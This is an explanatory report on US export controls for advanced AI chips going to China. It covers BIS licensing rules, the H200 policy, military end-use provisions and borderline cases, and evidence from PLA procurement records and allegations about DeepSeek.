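# Chip location verification and export controls on military use of AI chips

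## What do export controls on AI chips restrict?

Export controls on AI chips legally limit who outside the United States may receive the most powerful AI processors, and for what purpose. The US government has applied them to China since October 2022, largely to keep the chips from the Chinese armed forces. The limits still apply after a chip leaves the country, so enforcing them depends on finding out where it went. Methods for doing this, from an inspector's visit to an electronic check on the chip itself, are called location verification. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of it for exported AI chips.

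### The chips

An advanced AI chip performs a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading ones. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes their two uses, training and inference. In training, the chips build an AI model by processing vast datasets and adjusting the model's internal numbers. In inference, they run the finished model, for instance to answer a question or find a vehicle in a photograph. Training a leading model takes thousands of linked chips running for weeks or months. Running the model once takes far fewer, but a service with millions of users can need as many chips as training does.

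Chips are the easiest part of an AI system for a government to control. They have serial numbers, can be counted and must be physically shipped, while data, algorithms and finished models can be copied and sent across borders as files. Very few firms can make chips. American companies dominate design, and American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers provide the machines that chip factories need. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom Khawam quotes, considers the shortage of such chips the main obstacle to China overtaking the United States in AI.

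AI chip sales are less concentrated than manufacturing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that some customers buy directly from Nvidia, while others buy from server builders such as Dell and Super Micro or from resellers. A few major distributors supply many small resellers around the world. Governments can therefore monitor the handful of manufacturers much more easily than the buyers further down the supply chain.

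### How the regulations work

The US controls exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR cover dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter may need BIS's permission, called a licence, because of what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or what the recipient will do with it. BIS also publishes how it will treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it is almost certain to refuse, according to the law firm Fenwick. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its own facts.

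The export classification number 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and other assemblies that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre services company Introl, gives the same figure. The H200 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP stays the same, and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different format. In October 2023 BIS set the main threshold for data-centre chips at a TPP of 4,800, less than a third of the H200's. It set a lower threshold of 1,600 for chips with enough performance per unit of silicon area,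 so that a buyer could not simply assemble the same power from many small, dense chips.

An exporter needs a licence to send a chip of this class to Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the list of states under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It also needs one to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places, even if the chip is going elsewhere. These requirements apply to civilian as well as military buyers, so an exporter needs a licence to supply a hospital in Shanghai, just as it would to supply a naval laboratory.

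The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to send them items subject to the EAR, even where the destination alone would not require one. BIS announced 140 additions on December 2, 2024, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). Other rules cover military end use and depend on what the recipient does.

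TSMC makes Nvidia's chips mostly in Taiwan, and a chip may reach its buyer without ever touching American soil. The EAR cover it anyway, through a provision known as the foreign direct product rule, which extends BIS's authority to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The regulations also have separate terms for separate movements:

- An export takes an item out of the United States to another country.
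- A reexport takes it from one foreign country to another, for example from Singapore to China.
- A transfer (in-country) changes the end user or the end use within one foreign country. The chip may not move at all.

Foreign resellers are as liable under the EAR as American ones, which Avellar and Grunewald summarize as "the law follows the goods". Punishing foreign resellers is harder, however. BIS can impose civil penalties by itself, but a criminal case against someone abroad requires an indictment and then extradition. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a reseller's actions only if they had "knowledge" of a plan to divert the chips. Under BIS's guidance, warning signs in a sale create a duty to inquire, which limits how far these companies can plead ignorance.

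### From the first controls to the H200

The first controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on October 7, 2022, applied to certain advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making chips (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, BIS, 2023). The original test for a chip combined its processing power with the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower links. In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed from the test and adopted the TPP and density thresholds. Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fall below the thresholds. According to a BIS press release, both rounds of controls aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage".

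The second Trump administration changed its export policy more than once. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had published in its last days to create a worldwide licensing system with different tiers of countries. The Trump administration banned H20 sales to China in April 2025 and allowed them again a few months later. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the far more powerful H200, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, as JD Supra reported.

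David Sacks, then the White House official responsible for AI, supported sales to China. He argued that bans give the Chinese market to domestic chipmakers such as Huawei, while sales keep Chinese AI dependent on American hardware and preserve some leverage. Critics doubt that any conditions on the sales would be effective. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Khawam cites, expects the chips to help China's AI industry catch up and to reach China's military. He would prohibit all AI chip exports to China. Much of the disagreement is about whether Chinese firms would have too few chips without the sales. Khawam estimates that the new policy allows sales of at most nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026, which suggests that domestic supply alone could not have made up the shortfall that year.

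BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the policy into a rule on January 15, 2026. Applications to export chips to China moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and it often limits the speed of inference. The H200 is well below both limits, while the MI325X is just below the TPP limit, at 20,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not qualify; the B200, for example, has a TPP of about 36,000. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule was published, which excludes later products designed to fall just under the limits, and the exporter must certify several things about the buyer's security.

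A second change came on November 19, 2026, when BIS's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted the supply of large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies over a network, and added licence requirements for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of chips to a place, user or use that their authorisation does not allow. The controls as of early December 2026 are as follows.

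| Shipment of an H200-class or stronger chip | Treatment by BIS |
|---|---|
| H200-class, from the United States to an end user in China or Macau | Licence required; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| H200-class, to China from a third country, or between users inside China | Licence required; presumption of denial |
| Blackwell or stronger, to China by any route | Licence required; presumption of denial |
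| Any, to a Chinese-owned company's site outside China | Licence required; presumption of denial |
| Any, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence required, except for companies with US headquarters or a US parent, on condition of reporting |

Legal permission to export has led to only a brief period of trade. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told a House committee on July 14 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing had also been holding back purchases. In August it approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips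 from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in its third quarter. By mid-November it had stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The January licensing policy remains in force.

### End location, end user and end use

The table combines three facts that an enforcement officer has to establish separately: where a chip is (end location), which company or person owns or operates it (end user), and what it is used for (end use). Any one of these can be prohibited even when the other two are allowed. A smuggler who flies a server from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen changes its end location. A Malaysian company that sells the server to a front company across the street changes its end user, which a location check would not detect.

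The hardest case is one in which a military customer rents the chips remotely. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company obtains a licence for one rack of 32 H200s, on condition that no military customer uses them, and installs the rack in its data centre near Johor Bahru. The company then rents the rack, through an intermediary in Singapore, to a Chinese firm that designs missile guidance systems, and the firm's engineers log in from China. An inspector who visits the data centre would still find all 32 serial numbers, and a search of company registers would show Malaysian owners with no link to anyone on the Entity List. Neither check would reveal the breach, which depends on who is using the chips and for what. To find it, an investigator would need the cloud company's rental records and would have to identify the customer behind the intermediary. Even the customer's name would not show what the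 chips were used for, since a missile designer may also rent chips to run its payroll software.

Avellar and Grunewald draw the lines slightly differently, counting those who gain access to computing power as end users, along with buyers. Among checks that could be in place within about a year, they rate three ways of verifying location as highly effective: on-site inspections, surprise requests to send back a particular chip, and timing a chip's reply to a distant server. They rate no method of checking users or uses above medium, and they give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business.

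The November 2026 rule would not necessarily cover the rack in Johor either. Its restriction on remote access starts above a combined TPP of 12,000,000, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed that threshold, and the rack's 32 come to about 4 percent of it. The restriction would apply to the rack only as part of a larger supply to Chinese companies from the same data centre or from others linked to it.

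Similar commercial arrangements exist on a much larger scale. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could use these Blackwell chips in a Norwegian data centre belonging to Nscale, a British company. ByteDance is a consumer technology company, and BIS had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. Two thousand B200s have a combined TPP of about 72 million, six times the new threshold. The customer on paper was ByteDance's Singaporean subsidiary Spring, which provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for a US stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document identified Spring only as a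 significant customer.

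## What does the law say about military end use?

Under the EAR, a seller can need a licence because of certain uses of an item (military end use) or certain recipients (military end users). A sale to a military end user can require a licence whatever the purpose, even if a missile designer is buying a server to run its payroll. A civilian company's purchase can also require one because of a single military project. Renting is harder to classify, because BIS wrote these rules for goods that change hands.

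### The two military rules

The broader rule is section 744.21, BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*. An item has a military end use if someone builds it into military equipment, or if it "supports or contributes to" the equipment's operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, refurbishing, development or production. The rule covers equipment on the US Munitions List, the State Department's catalogue of weapons and other military items, and less sensitive military goods that BIS itself controls. The equipment need not be American, so a Chinese torpedo counts if it fits a description on the list. A chip in a missile's guidance system would qualify, and so would a data-centre chip used to simulate airflow over a new fighter's wing.

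Most of these terms come from hardware upkeep and fit AI software awkwardly. An army might use a language model to summarise reports or plan recruitment, and neither task clearly supports a listed piece of equipment. The definition of a military end user covers many of these cases. It includes the armed services, the national guard, the national police and government intelligence organisations, along with anyone else whose work is meant to serve a military end use, such as a missile designer. China's national police count even if they want a server only for traffic records.

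Military intelligence has its own rule, BIS's section 744.22. It covers far more goods than section 744.21 but far fewer recipients.

| | Section 744.21 (military) | Section 744.22 (military-intelligence) |
|---|---|---|
| Goods, for China | Those on a list in supplement no. 2 to part 744 | Everything subject to the EAR |
| Countries | Burma, Cambodia, China, Nicaragua and Venezuela; Belarus and Russia, for all goods | Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and embargoed states such as Iran and North Korea |
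| End users | Armed services, national police, civilian intelligence agencies and anyone whose work supports military end uses | Intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed services or national guard |
| End users outside their own country | Only those that BIS has listed | Only those that the rule names |
| Treatment of applications, for China | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

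Section 744.22 names only one Chinese organisation, the Intelligence Bureau of the Joint Staff Department, which is part of the military high command. The bureau is just an example, so an exporter must also recognise other Chinese military intelligence units.

BIS publishes the names of some military end users in the Military End-User (MEU) List. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides on additions and removals. A supplier needs a licence for any sale of supplement no. 2 goods involving a listed Chinese company, even as a middleman. A company can ask for removal by explaining why it is not a military end user.

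BIS states in the rule that the list is not complete for companies inside China, so an exporter cannot assume that an unlisted company is cleared. A listing also does not automatically cover a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its controls on certain listed entities to their affiliates, but it suspended the rule that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to January 10, 2027.

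### What counts as knowledge

An exporter violates either section only if it had "knowledge" of the military use or user when it shipped the item. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* summarises knowledge as actual knowledge or reason to know. The EAR's definition also covers awareness that a military use or user is highly probable, which the authorities can infer if the exporter consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

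Most evidence of knowledge comes from red flags, the warning signs that BIS lists in its guidance to exporters. Avellar and Grunewald give two examples: an order that does not match the buyer's stated needs, and a request for a configuration that would not suit the declared location. A seller that notices a red flag must resolve it before shipping. It also must not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product.

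BIS's guidance generally lets an exporter accept what the customer says if there are no red flags. A careless military buyer would probably reveal itself in its paperwork, but a front company with a plausible business plan may raise no suspicion. BIS can address this by notifying an exporter that a particular sale carries an unacceptable risk of military use. The exporter then needs a licence, whatever it knew beforehand. This power is useful only when the government has better information than the seller.

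### What the military rules add

An exporter needs a licence to send an H200 to anyone in China, but a military end use or end user changes how BIS reviews the application. Under section 744.21, BIS presumes denial for any item that needs a licence "for any reason" if it is going to a military end use or end user in China. An H200 that can qualify for case-by-case review when it is going to a Shanghai hospital would therefore face a presumption of denial if it were going to a naval hospital.

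The military rules matter most for weaker chips. A graphics processor too slow for classification 3A090 can usually go to a civilian buyer in China without a licence. But Supplement no. 2 includes many ordinary electronic components and computers of this kind, so the same processor needs a licence if the seller knows that a Chinese arms manufacturer will use it. Every product subject to the EAR needs a licence if it is for a military intelligence unit.

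The rules also apply to sales through third countries. For controlled chips, the headquarters test covers Chinese-owned companies abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS restated this in guidance on May 31, 2026. That test would not cover a German engineering firm with no Chinese owners that buys weaker chips and forwards them to a Chinese shipyard, but Section 744.21 covers the sale if the supplier knows the chips will help build warships in China. However, the section does not treat a Chinese arms company's unlisted office in Dubai as a military end user, because outside China only listed entities count.

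Finally, BIS can restrict what Americans do as well as what they ship. Section 744.6 applies to "US persons", meaning US citizens, permanent residents, companies and anyone in the United States. BIS's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*, a 2021 rule, extended the section to cover support for military intelligence and confirmed that the limits apply even when the goods are not subject to the EAR. An American engineer would therefore need a licence to help a Chinese military intelligence unit set up a cluster of entirely foreign chips.

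Section 744.6 mostly doesn't cover help for other parts of a foreign military, although State Department rules on defence services may prohibit it. In July 2024, BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* proposed to widen the limits on US persons and add a category of "military-support end users". As of June 2026, BIS's summary of part 744 still mentioned only military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction under section 744.6.

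### The May 2025 statement on training AI models

These rules leave it unclear whether a cloud provider breaks the law when a customer trains a military model on its chips. BIS (2025) addressed part of the question in a policy statement on May 13, the same day that it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The statement warned that access to advanced chips for training could enable military-intelligence uses and weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It named three activities that may need a licence:

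- supplying chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in those countries;
- transferring chips that a cloud provider or other company already holds, so that the recipient can do such training;
- providing support for such training as a US person, including through a contract, a service or a job.

In each case, the licence requirement depends on knowledge that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer would not meet that test. Training a model to schedule repairs for an army's trucks apparently would not either, because the statement does not cover ordinary military end use. The statement also covers only training, not renting chips to a customer to run a finished model.

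Law firms nevertheless thought the statement considerably increased the risk for cloud companies. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* argued that it put providers on notice that Chinese customers might be training such models, which could let BIS treat a provider as having known even if it had not asked. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that the underlying controls cover any item and any support by US persons, so a provider cannot avoid them by using less powerful chips. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training such models even if they had broken no rule. Losing access to American chips could cost a cloud provider that depends on them far more than a fine.

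### The conditions on H200 sales

The January 2026 rule on the H200 sets much more specific terms. The exporter, usually Nvidia or a server builder, must certify them in its licence application, relying partly on information from the buyer. An application that lacks the certification falls back to a presumption of denial. The rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security contains four conditions that bear on military use:

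- The chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, nor for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons.
- No military end user, and no company on the Entity List, will have remote access to the chips.
- The exporter gives BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and a list of any planned cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
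- If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its cloud customers will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a finished model) to anyone not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. They also will not give military users access to any algorithm trained on them.

The H200 conditions fill a gap in the general law by banning the army from remotely accessing the chips for any purpose, including payroll. Under section 744.21 alone, a Chinese cloud company could argue that it had transferred nothing to an army customer because it kept the chips.

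BIS may check the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but does not specify any. The only independent check the rule requires is for an American laboratory to confirm before shipment that the chips perform as the application states, so no outside body has to confirm anything about the customers. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, whom Khawam cites, see "significant verification challenges" in the certifications because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. They add that the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military.

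Tencent, for example, was among the first companies cleared to receive licensed H200s in August, even though the Defense Department identifies it as a "Chinese Military Company". That label comes from a different statute and does not by itself make a company a military end user under the EAR. An exporter could reasonably regard the label as a red flag, but BIS evidently did not treat it as disqualifying.

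### Three borderline cases

Suppose a Chinese engineering university orders 64 H200s for a shared computing cluster. The university's radar laboratory, which works under a navy contract, will use the cluster about a tenth of the time. Section 744.21 applies to items intended "entirely or in part" for a military end use, so the laboratory's share is enough to bring the whole order under the section. The exporter could not truthfully sign the H200 certification, and if the navy contract is public, the exporter would struggle to claim it didn't know about the military use.

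The answer is less certain if the university's biology department orders a separate machine for its own research. The university is a military end user only if it exists, as a whole, to support military end uses, and the regulation sets no threshold for how much defence work that takes. A university with a single defence contract probably does not qualify, while one that mainly trains weapons engineers probably does. Exporters have to judge this for themselves unless BIS settles the matter by listing the university.

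A Chinese cloud company might own 10,000 H200s and rent 50 of them to a naval institute. If the institute uses them to design a torpedo, the end use is clearly military because the chips contribute to the development of a listed weapon. Translating personnel files probably falls outside the definition, although the institute itself is a military end user. The H200 conditions forbid the institute any access, so the distinction doesn't matter under them. But the exporter's liability still depends on what it knew when it shipped the chips. If the institute signs up a year later under another company's name, the cloud company may have broken its commitments even though the exporter did nothing wrong.

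The hardest case for the law is a commercial model that an army adopts later. A Chinese company might train a general-purpose model on H200s and sell it to offices and hospitals, and two years later the army might be using it to sort drone footage. The chips had no military end use when they were exported, and a later change in use does not make a lawful sale illegal. The model is probably not on the Munitions List, so training it may never count as a military end use.

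The condition on model weights, which appears to address this, applies only where the buyer rents out computing power, so as written it does not cover a developer that buys chips purely for its own models. For companies that do run clouds, it may be stricter than BIS intended. Many Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would forbid a company such as Tencent from publishing a model trained on its licensed H200s without BIS's permission, because publication would pass the weights to many people not disclosed in any licence. Once the weights are public, the Chinese army can run the model on any suitable chips it has, including Chinese ones.

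### Military-civil fusion and the limits of a military-only ban

Cases like these are common in China partly because the government encourages them. Military-civil fusion is the state's policy of moving technology, staff and facilities between the civilian economy and the defence sector. In 2017, the Communist Party set up a commission under Xi Jinping to direct it. The policy encourages universities to take on defence research, private companies to bid for military contracts and the armed forces to adopt commercial products. BIS warned in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that China seeks advanced chips and supercomputers to build AI systems that would help it surpass US military capabilities.

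Many Chinese companies have no defence business despite the policy, and the United States also encourages its technology companies to work with its armed forces. To an exporter, an ordinary civilian customer can look the same as one that will take a military contract next year. The knowledge standard requires evidence about a particular customer, and a national policy provides very little of it.

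Some critics conclude that a ban limited to military customers cannot work. McGuire, whom Khawam quotes, argues that no policy on chip exports to China can be "simultaneously permissive, implementable, enforceable, and protective of US national security". If the same companies serve civilian and military customers, any sale for civilian use may also supply the military. US policy has largely followed this reasoning since 2022 by requiring licences for civilian buyers too. The November 2026 rule on remote access goes further. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies it by the danger of new weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, but the licence requirement depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how much computing power it receives, so enforcement officers do not have to prove a military purpose. The rule makes one exception based on use, for the recommendation systems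 of online shops and social media.

The H200 policy partly restores the distinction between civilian and military buyers. When it took effect, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS argued that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. That argument can hold even if some chips reach the military, as long as the benefits of the sales outweigh the resulting harm.

Military rules may also deter exporters even when they cannot stop a determined buyer. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion more expensive, and they propose that exporters collect no-military-use statements and screen customers against the MEU List in high-risk sales. Prosecutors can use a signed statement as evidence if it proves false, and wilful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison. Nvidia, Dell and the large distributors have a lot to lose, so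 they have good reason to turn down customers with visible military ties. A small reseller that can close and reopen under another name has much less to lose, and Chinese military institutes have continued to seek Nvidia chips through such intermediaries. The rules probably keep the armed forces from buying openly from major suppliers, but they are much weaker against a purchase through several intermediaries, or against a civilian company that buys chips honestly and takes on military work later.

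## Which military AI depends on the controlled chips?

The controlled chips matter most for training large AI models, and in China civilian companies do most of that training. An army can adapt a trained model on a single server, and a drone can recognise a tank using a chip too weak for the controls to cover. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has still spent years seeking Nvidia's best products, and its purchasing records give some idea of why.

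### How much computing each task takes

Engineers count the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Language models read and write text as tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Training takes roughly six FLOP per model weight for each token, and running the finished model takes roughly two.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion weights active for each one. This took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, for about eight weeks. A single gaming card a tenth as fast as an H200 would need about 3,000 years to do the same training. The largest American models have since been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

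Running a large model to summarise intelligence or compare battle plans takes far less computing power. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. A headquarters could use it to process a billion tokens of intercepted messages and news every day with about five H200s, assuming they ran at a third of their peak speed. Memory can be a tighter limit than speed, because the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, almost all of an H200's memory. By contrast, ten thousand AI agents probing foreign networks, each processing 50 tokens a second, would need more than 200 H200s, and probably several times that, because chips generate text less efficiently than they process input.

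A university laboratory can train a small model for a narrow task. Suppose an image detector needs 80 billion operations to examine one picture, and its developers train it on 100,000 labelled pictures of vehicles, going through the set 500 times. Training takes about three times as many operations per picture as running, so the total is 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One H200 would finish in about ten hours and the gaming card in about four days. The same detector on board a drone would need 2.4 trillion operations a second to examine 30 frames a second, which a small, low-power edge chip can manage.

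| Task | Rough computation | Hardware | Does it need controlled chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | 10²⁴ to over 10²⁶ FLOP in total | Thousands of chips for weeks or months | Yes, or a larger number of Chinese chips |
| Running a large model | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per answer | One chip to a few servers; hundreds or more for heavy use | They help, but Chinese chips can do it |
| Training a small model | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP in total | One workstation for hours or days | No |
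| Running a model on a weapon | 10¹² to 10¹³ operations a second | One edge chip | No |

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, divides the PLA's projects in much the same way. Combining data from many sensors, running language models and supporting commanders' decisions require advanced chips, while several computer vision applications do not. Bresnick therefore thinks it unreasonable to expect that stricter controls would endanger China's military AI "across the board".

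Controlled chips also have military uses other than AI. They are well suited to simulating airflow, explosions and radar reflections, and to guessing passwords. Some of the clearest evidence of military demand concerns such uses.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

The PLA publishes many of its unclassified needs as requests for proposals, in which a unit describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. If the unit chooses a supplier, it may publish an award notice. These documents are evidence that a unit wanted something and, if there was an award, that a supplier agreed to provide it, but they don't prove that the goods arrived.

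Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have studied these documents in the most detail. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, which they found with keyword searches and a language model. Many were for systems to help commanders make decisions, partly because the PLA sees these as a remedy for weaknesses in its officer corps. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines were often three to six months, so the PLA was probably experimenting more than equipping whole units. The public documents exclude classified projects, which may use the most computing.

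That study largely left out requests for chips. Two of its authors, McFaul and Bresnick, covered them in April 2026 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which found hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Sixteen H100s have about nine times the memory needed to run the larger model, so the laboratory may have planned to adapt the models as well. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell from their documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

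The largest study of chip purchases comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a particular chip model. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Some of these records predate US restrictions on the chip they name, so the totals are not counts of violations. The records also do not prove the acquisitions claimed in the title. Suppliers agreed to deliver chips in some cases, but the records do not document final delivery, as The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) pointed out.

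The records give more detail about what the chips were for. In January 2024, a unit of the PLA's Cyberspace Force sought four servers with A100s and required that they run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other buyers included units that simulate nuclear explosions and plan war games. WireScreen also found units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, which made the purchases look domestic.

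Most of the documented quantities are far too small to train a leading model, but one contract may be an exception. The National University of Defense Technology awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 computers. If each held eight AI chips, as a standard AI server does, the cluster would have 3,792 chips, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the number of chips per computer, and the award doesn't show that the computers were delivered.

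Wccftech's *AMD, NVIDIA & Intel's Advanced Chips Easily Available To Chinese Army* describes an earlier study that started from 66,321 PLA tenders and found 11 contracts from 2020 for American-designed processors. The suppliers were not under US sanctions. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. It found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing PLA ties still led, although 1,560 organisations won at least one contract.

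### Universities with military ties

University purchases are better documented, but their military purpose is harder to establish. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which researches military aircraft and missiles and has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two restricted H200 chips in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), which carried Reuters' investigation, reported that the chips cost 874,700 yuan and went to the management school. The purchase record is not evidence that anyone used them for weapons research.

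The university's rentals are clearer evidence of technical work. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for a server with eight H200s. The servers were for adapting existing models and training them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, half the price of buying two H200s. In April another of the university's institutes bought computing services that required at least 24 A100s, for simulations of structures and fluid flow that could be used for either a missile or an airliner.

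Several other investigations found purchases on a similar scale:

- The Harbin Institute of Technology, which works on missiles and satellites, bought a server with eight A100s in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*.
- Baptista, reporting on the same purchases for Reuters, identified two more universities that sought similar servers, but could not establish whether they had obtained them.
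- C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.
- At least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners have won bids since 2022 to supply military-linked organisations on the Entity List, The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* reported. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products.

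Fifty-six chips of the H800's speed would need more than five years to train DeepSeek-V3, but they would be more than enough to adapt it or to design a missile part. These cases support the claim that controls fail to stop small purchases, but they provide little evidence about whether the PLA could assemble enough chips to train a leading model of its own.

### The allegations about DeepSeek

DeepSeek matters more to this question than any university because it trains models that the PLA wants. In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official said that, besides letting the PLA download its published models, the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. The official also said that DeepSeek appeared more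 than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and affiliated organisations, had "large volumes" of H100s, and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. NDTV carried the interview under the title *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

The official remained anonymous and published no documents. Reuters could not verify the procurement data, and the official declined to say whether the attempts to evade the controls had succeeded. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had claimed. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek did not respond to questions about chips or shell companies.

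Later evidence supports part of the official's account. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for DeepSeek models to translate documents, analyse flight paths and control unmanned vehicles in groups, along with one for a cyber training range that would include "intelligent attack". These requests are good evidence that the PLA wants the models, but a unit or its contractor can download them without DeepSeek's help, so the allegation of direct support still depends on the official's word.

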